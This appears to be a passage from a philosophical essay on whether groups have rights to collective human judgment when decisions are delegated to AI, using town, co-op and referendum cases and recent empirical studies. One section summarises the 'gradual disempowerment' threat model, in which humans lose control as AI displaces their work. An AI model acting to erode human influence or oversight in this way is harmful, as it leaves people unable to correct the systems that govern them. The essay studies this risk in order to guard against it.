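Morauta notices that Réaume's appeal to willingness also works against group rights to participation. If nobody can have a duty to take part willingly, then a group has no right that people do so. Réaume avoids this problem because the group rights she defends don't require anyone to participate. They require outsiders not to interfere with the group's good and sometimes to provide resources for it. But an individual could surely claim a right against interference too, so it is no longer clear why only a group can hold the right.

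Jones, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the missing premise is a moral one about equal standing. Few people would accept that one resident alone could hold the town's right to govern itself, so they assume the right is the group's. This premise is a sounder basis for a group right than the structure of the good, but it applies equally to ordinary public goods that affect a whole group. Jones also points out that groups may have rights to goods that aren't participatory, like the pedestrian walkways in his example. A town could therefore still claim trained officers under Raz's conditions even if its judging turned out not to be participatory at all.

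### What a town does when it judges

Whether judging is participatory depends on which part of it someone cares about. When a town settles how much shade an extension may cast, at least these things can happen:

- **Good outcomes.** The rule is fair, and officers apply it correctly.
- **Exchange of reasons.** Residents, officers and councillors put arguments to each other and have to answer them.
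- **Dependence.** The result would have been different if the exchange had gone differently.
- **Joint authorship.** The residents can truthfully see the decision as one they made together.

Good outcomes are not participatory. The neighbour whose garden keeps its sunlight enjoys it whether or not other gardens keep theirs. An AI system could also make fair and correct rulings, possibly better than the officers could.

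The exchange of reasons is participatory, and AI could supply something very similar. A system could argue with a resident about the shade rule at any hour and for as long as she liked, and she might end up with better reasons than she started with. But if all 20,000 residents did this on the same evening, the town would have had 20,000 separate conversations. *Why Group Membership Matters*, a paper on the moral significance of belonging to social groups, uses Réaume's idea to distinguish people who do the same thing at the same time from people who share an activity. The residents would only be doing the same thing at the same time. An AI system that spoke at a public meeting would be less of a problem, since the neighbours would still be answering each other.

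An AI system can only leave room for dependence, because dependence consists in the residents' own reasons making a difference. If the system predicted what the residents would decide if they met and were well informed, and then decided that, it would only be imitating dependence. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl reject a similar argument for lottocracy, a system that picks legislators from the public by lot. Its defenders could argue that citizens outside the chamber would have voted the same way had they been inside it. Lovett and Zuehl reply that a hypothetical connection is not enough, and that what people want has to be among the actual causes of the policy.

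Lovett and Zuehl's own proposal is that democracy is valuable apart from its results because it makes joint authorship possible. On their view, a person leads an autonomous life when its main features express her intentions. No citizen controls national policy in that way, but people can also have intentions together. Suppose two people decide to paint their house blue. Each intends that they paint it together, their plans fit (one takes the front and back, the other the sides), and neither would start unless the other was going to do her part. If the house turns blue as a result, they are joint authors of its colour. Lovett and Zuehl think millions of voters can be joint authors of a law in the same way.

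Lovett and Zuehl's main evidence is a thought experiment that closely resembles the town's case. A reliable deity writes an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws, and a society considers replacing its legislature with it. They concede that a society as unjust as ours would have strong reasons to switch, but conclude that its citizens would lose the authorship of their common affairs. This loss is distinct from inequality, because everyone is equally powerless under the algorithm, and from coercion, if only agents can coerce.

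The argument depends heavily on readers sharing the intuition. Anyone who thinks good laws are the whole point of a legislature will see no loss here. Lovett and Zuehl acknowledge that some philosophers find the case too far-fetched to judge, and they offer a more familiar parallel in the complaint that rigid constitutions let the dead govern the living. But the political philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom they cite as an opponent, thinks if rule by the dead is bad, it is bad only because of its effects.

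Morauta defines a participatory good as one that consists in an activity needing more than one person and that has value even if it produces nothing further. If the intuition is sound, authoring a rule together meets both conditions. It is also a good for each author. Lovett and Zuehl reject the idea that the autonomy belongs to "The People", as an agent with a will of its own, because they can't see how that would benefit citizens whose own wills differ from it.

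Citizens who take no part in judging miss this good, and those who lose a vote get less of it than those who win. Lovett and Zuehl note, however, that people who disagree about whether Britain's health service should get £190 billion or £200 billion may still be joint authors of its existence. A resident who lost the argument about shade might likewise be a joint author of the decision to have a shade rule at all. But a minority that loses every time gets little of the good and would have little reason to defend a right based on it.

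An AI system could produce the feeling of authorship, for instance by sending every resident a letter about "the rule you made". But the feeling would be false unless the residents' intentions had shaped the rule.

### A referendum on one system's advice

Suppose the town votes on closing the high street to cars. Every voter asks the same AI system what to do, it recommends closure, and the vote is unanimous. Formally, the residents still make the decision, since each could have voted the other way and the council carries out the result. But if an update from the supplier had tilted the model towards cars, the same residents would have voted against closure without any of them having changed their mind about anything.

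How much the voters have lost depends on how they used the advice. One tells the system that she runs a shop with daily deliveries and has a child with asthma, questions its answer and then votes. Another only asks which box to tick. Lovett and Zuehl require an author's aims to be authentic, which rules out aims she was manipulated into, and they think autonomous choice takes some knowledge and rationality. The shopkeeper seems to meet these conditions. The other voter is perhaps an author of the town's reliance on the system, but hardly of the closure.

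Lovett and Zuehl's example of joint authorship is the Democratic voters who elected Franklin Roosevelt in 1932. They say these voters may have shared an intention to bring in social security, and the voters could share it without all speaking to one another. Similarly, a town's shopkeepers could each consult the system carefully and jointly author the closure, yet no longer exchange reasons with one another. Someone who wants to protect judging together has to say whether shared authorship is enough.

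Voters have always taken cues from parties, newspapers and their families, and few people think this ends self-government. But the cues usually conflict, so people who follow different ones have to argue with each other. In the referendum, nobody has anyone to argue with. The same would be true if the whole town obeyed a single newspaper, so the complaint is about uniform advice, and AI matters only because it might make that uniformity more common.

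It is also hard to say who has wronged the voters. The council held a fair vote, and residents were entitled to seek advice wherever they liked. Lovett and Zuehl compare citizens in this position to adult children, whose parents owe them the chance to make their own decisions even if their wishes aren't really their own. The result should therefore stand. At most, a group right might oblige the council to arrange public meetings before the next vote, which residents could choose not to attend.

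### A well-run town with a debating club

In a second version of the town, an AI system makes all the decisions, including the policy ones, and makes them well. No resident or councillor can change its rulings or get rid of it. Every Thursday 200 residents meet to debate whether the shade rule is fair and which roads need repair. Their discussions are better than the council's used to be, perhaps because nobody has to get through an agenda, but they have no effect on the decisions.

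The club is a participatory good, and its members also get good outcomes. If judging together were only a matter of exchanging reasons, this town would have lost nothing. Most people would probably say it has lost a great deal, which suggests they care whether decisions depend on their judgment. The town used to share responsibility for the shade rule, and the club's members now share only their opinions about it.

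It matters a lot whether the residents could get rid of the system. Lovett and Zuehl discuss small societies whose elders decide everything but would lose power as soon as people stopped accepting them. The people there are authors of the arrangement, though not of the elders' decisions. Similarly, if the residents could vote the AI system out, they would be joint authors of the arrangement, though not of the shade rule. The club would also regain some influence, since its members could campaign. If the transfer is irrevocable, the residents lose authorship of both, even if they are delighted with the system. Lovett and Zuehl make a similar point about the American soldiers who helped liberate France. The privates presumably shared the generals' goal, but they could not have chosen to invade Belgium instead, and they were not governing themselves.

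A designer could feed the club's minutes into the system. If the club's resolutions bound the system, the club would be the council again, with the system carrying out its decisions. If the system only treated the minutes as evidence of what residents like, the members would influence the result roughly as survey respondents do. Lovett and Zuehl say that when a third party constantly arranges the world so that people's joint intentions come true, the outcome may not express those intentions. That doubt seems to apply when the system uses the minutes only as evidence.

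Participation was limited in the old town too. If a dozen people had ever sat on its planning committee, the other 19,988 mostly took no part in judging. Lovett and Zuehl would reply that a person's authorship doesn't shrink with her individual influence. It depends on how far the intention she shares with others shaped the result, and she needs only some causal part in it. A resident who voted for a councillor because of the councillor's planning policy would count as an author, but one who never votes would not. So the participatory good extends well beyond the committee, but in a weaker form, and for many residents the human office remains an ordinary public good that they are glad to have but take no part in.

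### The last human judge

In the third case, an otherwise automated court system has one human judge left. She hears anyone who asks for her, gives reasons, and answers for her decisions. A litigant in her courtroom gets everything that the individual right to a human decision promises. She could also be put on trial herself one day, which matters to defenders of the jury.

She lacks other judges who might overrule her, dissent from her or rely on her reasoning in their own cases. *Why Group Membership Matters* describes a medicine man whose community has been assimilated into the wider society. He can go through the motions, but nobody is left who recognises the role, so he is no longer a medicine man in any but a trivial sense. The judge is better off, because litigants still come to her, the state presumably enforces her orders, and she can draw on the published decisions of earlier judges.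 According to the paper, a person can enjoy a participatory good with nobody else present, as when she speaks her language in her bedroom, provided that there is a community who could understand her. The judge's reasons would still have that kind of audience if the country were training new judges, but if it isn't, no later judge will rely on them.

The case of the last judge shows most clearly that the individual claim can be met when the collective claim is not. Every litigant who wants a human decision gets one, but the society no longer works out its law through people who answer each other. Restoring that would take more judges, and it isn't obvious that she, or any single litigant, has a right to them.

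### Rights that one participant might hold

Morauta thinks that individuals can have rights to participatory goods, and he gives two kinds of counter-example to Réaume. The more surprising kind involves what he calls an actualization right, a right that the joint activity take place. In his example, Stephen plays the trumpet in a jazz trio. He is exhausted and would have to borrow an instrument, and he comes to the evening's improvisation only because he has obligations to the others and to the record label. The players still respond to each other as they always do, so the good is fully there. Another member of the trio could have had a right that he come. Morauta expects the same to be true of some choir concerts, village ceremonies and children's weekly telephone calls to their grandparents.

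A planning panel works the same way. If a tired councillor attends only because she must, but then listens and argues, the panel judges no worse. So compulsion doesn't always spoil the good, and step four of Réaume's argument is too sweeping. But Stephen had joined a trio and the councillor had accepted a seat, so these examples don't support a claim by the last judge on people who never agreed to become judges. Morauta also thinks that for some goods, such as speaking one's native language, a person's interest is probably too weak to oblige others to join in.

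His other kind of counter-example is the conditional right, which he thinks is common and important. This is a right to take part if enough others choose to, without any right that they do. The right to marry is an example, since it doesn't oblige anyone to accept a proposal. In the town, each resident would have a right to help decide planning cases as long as enough others turned up, and the council could not take the decisions away from them. This would achieve most of what a collective right would, but each resident would hold it separately.

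Two people who choose to speak their language need only each other, but residents who choose to decide a permit also need authority over the applicant, and turning up doesn't give it to them. Whether people or an AI system should have that authority affects the whole town, including residents who would prefer the system, and no resident can settle it alone without the unequal standing that Jones finds unacceptable. The conditional right therefore protects the debating club fully, but it protects a planning panel only once the town has left the authority with people.

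Goemans (2018), in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, distinguishes threshold actions, which are necessary to produce a participatory good at all, from surplus actions, which only add to a good that would exist without them. He thinks Réaume is right about threshold actions and Morauta about surplus ones. If a panel needs three members to sit, a fourth volunteer adds a surplus action. If only two residents are willing, a third person's joining would be a threshold action, and on Réaume's view neither of the two has a right to it.

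Goemans argues that both groups and individuals should hold such rights, and that the law should let groups sue. He is writing about speakers of minority languages who live intermingled with the majority. Residents who want human judgment are in a similar position. They are scattered among neighbours who may not care, and their council may oppose them. Legal standing as a group would let them complain without finding a resident whose own case had gone wrong.

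### When the members hand it over themselves

Réaume's rights hold against outsiders. A linguistic minority can demand that the majority not suppress its language, and perhaps that the majority pay for schools or interpreters, but it cannot force its own members to speak the language. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka calls a limit on outsiders an external protection and a limit on members an internal restriction, and Réaume offers only external protections. This suits minority languages, where much of the pressure comes from a dominant majority. But the people who give up collective judgment are mostly the group's own members. The town's council signed the contract, its residents like the five-minute rulings, and its voters asked the system what to do in the referendum.

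A right against outsiders would still apply against a ministry that ordered every council to automate, and against a supplier that changed the town's rules through a software update nobody in the town had approved.

On the collective conception the council is separate from the residents, so they could ask it for the kind of support that Réaume allows a minority to ask of the majority, such as trained officers and records that people can read. The residents themselves would pay for the office, at £400,000 a year or £20 each, and some would rather not. But the tax does not require them to take part or to value the office. Marmor's view leaves room for such a tax. He denies that a cultural group has a right against its own members that they keep its culture alive, but he thinks it may have a right, even against them, to spend shared resources on activities that help the culture survive. In his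 example, a group may not enforce a dress code by direct pressure, but it may subsidise schooling or recreation and make the dress code a condition of the subsidy. By the same reasoning, a town could pay residents for their evenings on a planning panel, but it should not fine those who stay at home.

However, Marmor adds the awkward condition that people have rights only in connection with common goods that already exist, and no right to have one created. His example is Yiddish culture, which he regards as practically extinct. Since no distinct minority in any liberal country still practises it, he concludes that nobody has a right to it. A town whose officers retired long ago and whose residents have forgotten how to make decisions would be in the same position. Its claim would be strongest just before the transfer and would fade afterwards, and a council that violated its duty thoroughly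 enough would eventually be free of it. The residents could still complain about the original destruction, but they could not demand, on this ground, that anyone rebuild the practice.

Political power may be an exception, because it doesn't die out as a culture can. Marmor says that people have no right to political power as such, but that where it exists they have a right to a fair share of it. When an AI system governs the town, the residents are equal because none of them has any political power. This satisfies the right if fairness means only that no person has more power than another, as under the deity's algorithm, but not if it means that each resident has a share in whatever power governs the town. Marmor was writing about power that people hold over each other, so he didn't need to choose between these readings. The second seems closer to the point of democracy, which he describes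 as an equal distribution of political power.

Members might also have a lighter duty not to abolish the town's judging beyond recovery. Réaume's reasons for not binding members are that duties to take part can be onerous and can spoil the good. Neither reason applies here, because the lighter duty doesn't require anyone to attend anything. It still burdens residents who want to transfer the judging permanently, but far less than compulsory evenings on a panel would.

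Even this duty faces a problem if the residents deliberately hand over their judgment. Suppose they argue for a year and then vote 60 to 40 to give planning permanently to an AI system. They really did exchange reasons, the result depended on that exchange, and the majority are joint authors of the result. Using a right to strike down the vote would override one instance of judging together to keep later ones possible.

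Usually there would be no such vote. If nine residents are willing to sit on a panel that needs three, the first six to drop out each withdraw what is, in Goemans's terms, only a surplus action. The seventh stops the panel from sitting, though she has done the same thing as the six before her.

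## Protecting a group from delegation that suits each member

All seven volunteers who dropped out of the planning panel may have had good reasons. Even so, decisions like theirs can together leave everyone worse off, including the people who made them, and that harm can be quantified.

Take a housing co-operative whose 1,000 members vote each month on repairs, rents and contracts. A member can hand her vote to an AI agent, which reads the papers and votes for her. This saves her evenings that she values at £10 a year. But the co-op then has one fewer member reading the papers, and the members who read them are the ones who notice when a builder's quote is too high. Suppose each member who delegates costs every member, herself included, 3p a year.

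A member who delegates gains £10 and loses 3p, whatever the others do, so she delegates. The other 999 reason the same way. Each member has then gained £10 and lost 1,000 × 3p = £30, so she is £20 worse off than if nobody had delegated. She can't fix this alone, because taking her vote back would cost her £10 and save her 3p.

More generally, suppose each of *n* members gains *b* by delegating, and each delegation costs every member *c*. A member delegates whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but universal delegation harms everyone whenever *nc* is greater than *b*. In the co-op, the break-even cost is £10 ÷ 1,000, or 1p. Below 1p, the members gain by delegating. Between 1p and £10, they still delegate but end up poorer. Everybody's choice to delegate is therefore very weak evidence that delegation is good for them. Plea bargaining may follow the same pattern, since a defendant can have good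 reason to give up her trial even if everyone loses when juries hardly ever sit.

### Unequal gains and tipping points

Members rarely gain equally from delegating. Suppose 300 of them gain £40 each, perhaps because they work nights or find the papers hard to read, while the other 700 still gain £10 each. If everyone delegates, each of the 300 ends up £10 better off and each of the 700 ends up £20 worse off. A ban would then deprive the 300 of their £10 gain.

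Each delegated vote costs the co-op £30 in total (3p for each of 1,000 members). Delegating is worth that much only to the 300 night workers. If only they delegated, the loss would fall to £9 a member, but the other 700 would get nothing in return. A £30 charge on each delegated vote, with the proceeds shared equally among all members, would limit delegation to the night workers and compensate everyone for the loss. The £9,000 they paid would give each member back £9.

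| | Each of the 300 | Each of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody delegates | £0 | £0 |
| Everyone delegates | +£10 | −£20 |
| Only the 300 delegate | +£31 | −£9 |
| £30 charge, proceeds shared equally | +£10 | £0 |

The 300 do as well under the charge as they do when everyone delegates, and the 700 lose nothing. A ban is worse for the 300 and no better for anyone else. So a shared loss doesn't show that nobody should delegate. To set the charge, the co-op needs to know roughly how large the loss is.

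The loss might also come all at once. Suppose 50 attentive readers are enough to catch every bad contract, so 950 members can delegate without harm, but the next to do so costs every member £30. A member who knew she would be the 951st would keep reading, since delegating would gain her £10 and lose her £30. If she were unsure, she would keep reading only if she thought the chance of being the 951st was more than one in three, and in a group of 1,000 she will seldom have reason to think so. If nobody knows where the tipping point lies, and it is equally likely to be anywhere from the first delegation to the thousandth, each delegation has an expected cost to every member of £30 ÷ 1,000, which is again 3p.

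The remedy is cheaper, however, if there is a tipping point. The co-op could pay 50 members £10 each to keep reading. This would cost each member 50p and leave everyone £9.50 better off than if nobody had delegated. The payments would protect the co-op's contracts, but the good of deciding things together would still shrink with each member who stopped taking part.

### What a right adds to a charge or a ban

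Charges, quotas and by-laws change what members do. A right doesn't further change what each member gains or loses, but it matters when the board loses interest in protecting them. Suppose the board drops the £30 charge because the agents' supplier has offered it a discount. If the members had a right to be protected from the loss, the board has wronged them, and a court could perhaps order it to bring back the charge.

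The co-op fits Raz's conditions for a collective right quite well. One member's interest in stopping one delegation is worth 3p, too little to justify requiring a neighbour to give up £10 of free evenings, but the interests of all 1,000 members are together worth £30. However, the members who would hold the right are also the ones delegating. Given Preda's point about joint holders, the duty would have to fall on the board, which runs the voting system, or on the supplier.

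An individual right that each member could waive would not help. If every co-op member had a right to human voting and could waive it individually, or accept a small payment for doing so, most would presumably give it up for the £10. The consent exception in Article 22 of the GDPR has this weakness.

The usual legal answer is an inalienability rule, which stops a holder from selling, waiving or giving away an entitlement, even when buyer and seller both want the sale. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, compares this rule with two other kinds of protection. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without the holder's consent and pay a price set by a court or other public body.

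One reason they give for such a rule is harm to outsiders. They imagine a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter. His neighbours could pool their money and pay him not to, but if there are many, each will hope that the others pay. When it is also hard to put a price on the damage, forbidding the sale may be the cheapest solution. In the co-op, a penny from each of the other 999 members would be just enough to persuade one member to keep reading. Persuading all 1,000 would take 999,000 such payments.

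Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985) distinguishes rules that forbid both sales and gifts, such as those for votes in public elections, from rules that forbid only sales. She defended many of these rules as second-best remedies for cases where a more exact one would be too expensive to run. The co-op could adopt a similar intermediate rule that lets a member lend her vote to a neighbour who reads the papers but forbids her to hand it to software.

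Limits on working hours are an example. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill supposed that factory workers would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten for the same pay. Each would still be tempted to work a tenth hour for extra money, and if enough did so, ten hours would become normal again and the extra money would disappear. Mill thought workers might need a law to carry out their wishes, although he did not recommend a nine-hour law.

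The EU's *Working Time Directive* (2003) contains a protection that workers can waive and one that they can't. It caps the average working week at 48 hours, but member states may let individual workers agree to work longer. Britain allowed this as a member and still does. If employers prefer applicants who sign, workers who refuse have a harder time finding a job, and the cap then protects mainly the workers whose employers never wanted longer hours. The directive also guarantees four weeks' paid leave a year, which an employer can't replace with money unless the job is ending, even if the worker would prefer the money.

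The comparison is limited because working-hours law partly protects employees from a stronger party, whereas nobody in the co-op is pressuring anyone, and because hours are easier to check than judgment. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) count it as delegation when someone acts on an AI recommendation in an important matter with little checking or independent thought. A co-op member can do that at home and then vote in person. An inalienability rule can therefore keep the formal power to decide with humans, but it can't make them study the issue themselves.

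### Disempowerment without a plan

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey.

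As AI takes over the work, the need for people shrinks, and so does much of their influence. This can happen just because firms, officials and consumers follow their own incentives, even if nobody intends it and no AI system seeks power. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. When people lose influence in one area, their influence in others weakens too, since companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.

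In the co-op, a member who keeps reading loses only the £10 she could have saved. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, competitors eventually drive out those who hold back, and the loss may be permanent, because the people who would want to reverse it no longer have the means. The paper also gives a reason to doubt the £30 charge. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as has happened in some states funded by oil. A co-op board that depended on the charge might likewise begin to welcome delegation.

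This argument includes no measurements of the decline it predicts, though the paper proposes some, such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume uninterrupted technological progress. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions already in place may survive the loss of this kind of dependence. That gives some support to creating protections early.

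### What researchers have measured

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno conclude that existing studies don't establish widespread delegation in their strong sense, because most record what people intend to do or say they do. The evidence on collective effects mostly concerns people who use AI for help with writing, research or games, which is a milder form of reliance than letting AI decide.

The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues, used a language model to find AI-assisted work among 41.3 million scientific papers and checked the model's choices against experts' labels. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six fields, including physics, biology and medicine, according to Physics World. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists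 who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But it also reports that AI adoption is associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists study and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another.

The pattern resembles the co-op's, with large gains for individuals and a small loss that everyone shares. But scientists who take up AI may have been more productive to begin with, and "AI" over those 45 years includes many tools that came long before chatbots. There is also no common unit for comparing three times as many papers with 4.63% fewer topics. Science as a whole may still have gained.

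Research on writing and ideas supports the same conclusion. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that in three studies from 2024, essays by people added two to eight times as much to the variety of the whole collection as essays by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case in toy design, where 6% of ideas generated with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of human ideas. The same review covers a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. They played better individually, but their openings became more alike. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) is closest to the co-op example because it covers the effects of rising adoption. Individual work improved and took less effort, but variety across users fell as more people adopted AI.

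The narrowing is not inevitable. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomised trials with creative writing tasks. Participants rewarded for originality relative to their peers produced a more varied body of work than those rewarded for quality alone. They still used AI but copied less of its text word for word. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) describes an experiment with all-human, all-AI and mixed groups, in which combining people and AI agents helped the search for ideas.

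Some evidence on the upkeep of shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post problems and anyone can read the answers. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cite a study that found questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. They add that the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis instead of disappearing. Other programmers can't read a private chat, so for them this may be little different from losing the reasoning, but a company that keeps its own wiki has lost much less.

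None of these studies shows a group that ended up worse off overall, as the co-op does.

### What only models show

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a society in which that does happen. In their model, each person has to get two things right, something general (how a disease works, say) and something about her own case (what this patient has). Knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge. Her effort teaches her about her case and, as a by-product, adds a little to what everyone knows. She ignores this addition because her own share of the benefit is negligible. The AI system advises only on the case. The better its advice, the less it pays her to make an effort, and the less everyone learns. Shared knowledge then changes as follows:

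1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *λE*) + *Σ*²

Here *X* is how precise shared knowledge is now, and *X*′ is how precise it will be in the next period. *E* is everyone's combined effort, *λ* is how much a unit of effort adds, and *Σ*² is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge outdated. When *E* falls, *X*′ falls, which leaves less shared knowledge to combine with effort. People then gain even less from effort, so *E* falls further.

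How much shared knowledge is lost depends on how sharply people cut their effort when its reward falls. If a 1% drop in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, shared knowledge settles at a lower level as AI improves. If effort falls by more than 4%, shared knowledge that starts below a tipping point disappears, and once AI advice is accurate enough, it disappears from any starting level. In both cases, people's welfare first rises with AI accuracy and later falls, because extra accuracy brings smaller and smaller benefits while shared knowledge becomes scarcer and each further loss of it hurts more.

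This paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results hold only under its assumptions. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the whole result depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which nobody has estimated. They also criticise the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that AI has helped design new proteins, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. In an extension where AI generates some data of its own, they find that some knowledge survives the collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want. A few older members who read the co-op's papers out of habit, whether or not they benefit, could delay the tipping point for years.

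Other theoretical work finds similar traps. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models an arms race in which everyone would prefer less AI use, but each person keeps using it to avoid falling behind. It also treats a population's ability to check AI output as a public good. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026), a separate paper from Kallel and El Louadi's, argues that companies that cut entry-level jobs each save money and expect to hire experts later, but somebody has to train those experts. The town's ageing officers are a small example. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing several specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect, which suggests that a group could lose something by adopting the same system as everyone else.

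### When the loss is small or the group has rivals

The measurements show the direction of some shared effects but not how much they cost, so the true cost of a delegation could be less than the penny in the co-op example. The gains from delegating will also probably grow as AI improves. If each member gained £50 and the shared loss stayed at £30 each, universal delegation would leave everyone £20 better off.

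Uncertainty about whether there is a tipping point weakens the case for a ban much more than the case for a paid reserve of readers. A ban costs £10 a member to avoid a possible loss of £30, so it is worth having only if the chance of that loss exceeds one in three. Fifty paid readers cost 50p a member, so they are worth having if the chance exceeds one in sixty. On present evidence, a right to a reserve of human judgment seems much easier to defend than a right to a ban on delegation.

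Members' preferences may also change. After ten years of delegating, they might no longer care whether the co-op's decisions are theirs. If so, part of the loss is gone, though they would still overpay the builder. Defenders could reply that delegation caused the change and so can't be justified by it. But most tastes have causes that nobody chose, and people are entitled to stop caring about meetings. The reply would be stronger with evidence that members regretted the change after learning its cause. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect it to become hard to find a population whose behaviour AI has not already shaped, so researchers who want to compare preferences before and after delegation would have to record current ones soon.

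Rival groups are a more serious difficulty. Suppose two co-ops bid for the same building plots, and universal delegation within a co-op still costs each of its members £20. If only one co-op delegates, its agents bid faster and take £25 from each member of the other, which leaves its own members £5 ahead. If both delegate, everyone loses £20, and if both abstain, nobody loses anything. Each co-op therefore does better by delegating, whatever the other does. If the members of one co-op bind only themselves to abstain and the other co-op delegates, they lose £25 each instead of £20.

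The protection then has to cover both co-ops. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about countries. They regard limits on AI's influence as mostly stopgaps, because the countries that gave up the most human control might become the most powerful. The countries that founded the International Labour Organization in 1919 had this problem with working hours. Its first convention set a 48-hour week for industry, but Britain and the United States never ratified it. The objection is strongest for states and for firms in the same market. It is much weaker for a town's planning panel, since a town loses little if its neighbour decides about garden shade more quickly.

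Finally, an ordinary policy may be enough to protect the group. Jo and Raghavan got more varied writing by changing what they paid for, without restricting anyone's use of AI. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, in their model, sharing human knowledge more widely always raises welfare, and this sharing requires no one to give up good advice. Their more drastic remedy, as the MIT Stone Center summarises it, is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A patient would have a strong complaint against a rule that made her medical advice worse to keep other people studying.

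Policies are also easier to correct than rights. If the shared cost turns out to be half a penny, the board can abolish the charge next month, while an inalienable right would keep the outdated estimate in force. But this ease is a weakness if abolishing a policy saves money straight away and the harm appears years later, after the last readers have left. A right to the reserve would let a member challenge the board's decision while some people still knew how to read the accounts. The board would remain free to choose how to keep those people, and to let everyone else delegate.

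## Whether a people may vote to transfer its judgment to AI

The co-op's members delegated one at a time and never decided to do so as a group. A people could decide openly. Suppose a country with five million voters holds a referendum on replacing its parliament with an AI system that would pass the laws, set the taxes and direct the ministries. The campaign lasts a year, both sides get the same airtime, nobody tampers with the count, and the proposal wins. Whether these people have used their right to govern themselves or given it up depends on what self-determination means.

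In one sense, self-determination is a people's power to choose its form of government. Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, grants all peoples the right of self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status". According to Miller (2015), in *Is there a human right to democracy?*, one obvious meaning of this phrase is that peoples decide for themselves what kind of government they will have. In this sense, a people exercises self-determination whether it chooses a king, a parliament or an AI system.

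In the other sense, self-determination is a status that a people has from day to day. Kis, in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets two conditions for it. The citizens as a body must "rule their officials, in the final analysis, rather than vice versa", a phrase he borrows from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, and the laws must treat every citizen with equal concern and respect. A people can lose this status through conquest or a coup, but also through a fair referendum.

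Voters who choose AI rule therefore genuinely use their power, and may end their status by doing so. If nobody can undo the vote, they also end that power, because a people that can never change its government again no longer chooses it.

### The case for respecting the vote

The simplest ground for overriding the referendum would be an individual human right to democracy, since a majority can't vote away a minority's human rights. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights seems to contain such a right, as it entitles everyone to take part in the government of their country and calls for periodic elections with equal suffrage. Miller points out that this right conflicts with a people's right to choose its own institutions, and he rejects it. In his view, human rights secure the conditions of a minimally decent life, and people can lead decent lives without equal votes. Because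 every right also burdens somebody, he recognises only the least demanding version that secures those conditions.

People might still need democracy to protect their other rights. The economist Amartya Sen claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent country with a democratic government and a relatively free press. Miller replies that the press and opposition parties may be the main protection against famine, and that Britain had both in 1832, when only about 5% of the population could vote.

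Miller also discusses Andrew Altman and Kit Wellman, who reject a human right to democracy in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009). They argue that people without a right to a fair trial would live in constant insecurity, whereas a strong statistical link between democracy and human rights gives people only a reason to claim democracy. Miller suspects that their standard for a human right is too demanding, though he also rejects a human right to democracy. Their argument answers the objection that a single citizen's human right to democracy is enough to block the referendum. It doesn't show that a bare majority may make the transfer, or that any majority may make it permanent.

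Miller himself stops well short of that. He thinks everyone has a human right to political inclusion, which must give people the power to check political decision-makers, for instance by removing them from office or voting against their decisions in a referendum. He doesn't discuss AI, but a government that voters could dismiss would satisfy this right, and one they could never dismiss or overrule would violate it. A supporter of the transfer might say that nobody needs a check on a system that never abuses anyone. Miller answers a similar point about trials by saying that people would not need fair trials in a world without false accusations, but that this is no reason to do without them in ours.

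Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, would let voters decide more than Miller would. He accepts that "everything is up for grabs in a democracy", including the rights that make it a democracy, as long as people disagree about them in good faith. If voters may not decide a disputed question, someone must already have settled it, and Waldron asks who did and how.

He also thinks that people lose some self-government when someone else imposes the right answer on them. He imagines the Queen decreeing a better voting system for Britain because politicians could not agree on one. New Zealanders settled the same question in two referendums. Even if the Queen had chosen correctly, the British would have lost some self-government that the New Zealanders kept. By the same reasoning, a court that cancelled the AI referendum would take some self-government from the voters, even if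 the court were right about what self-government requires.

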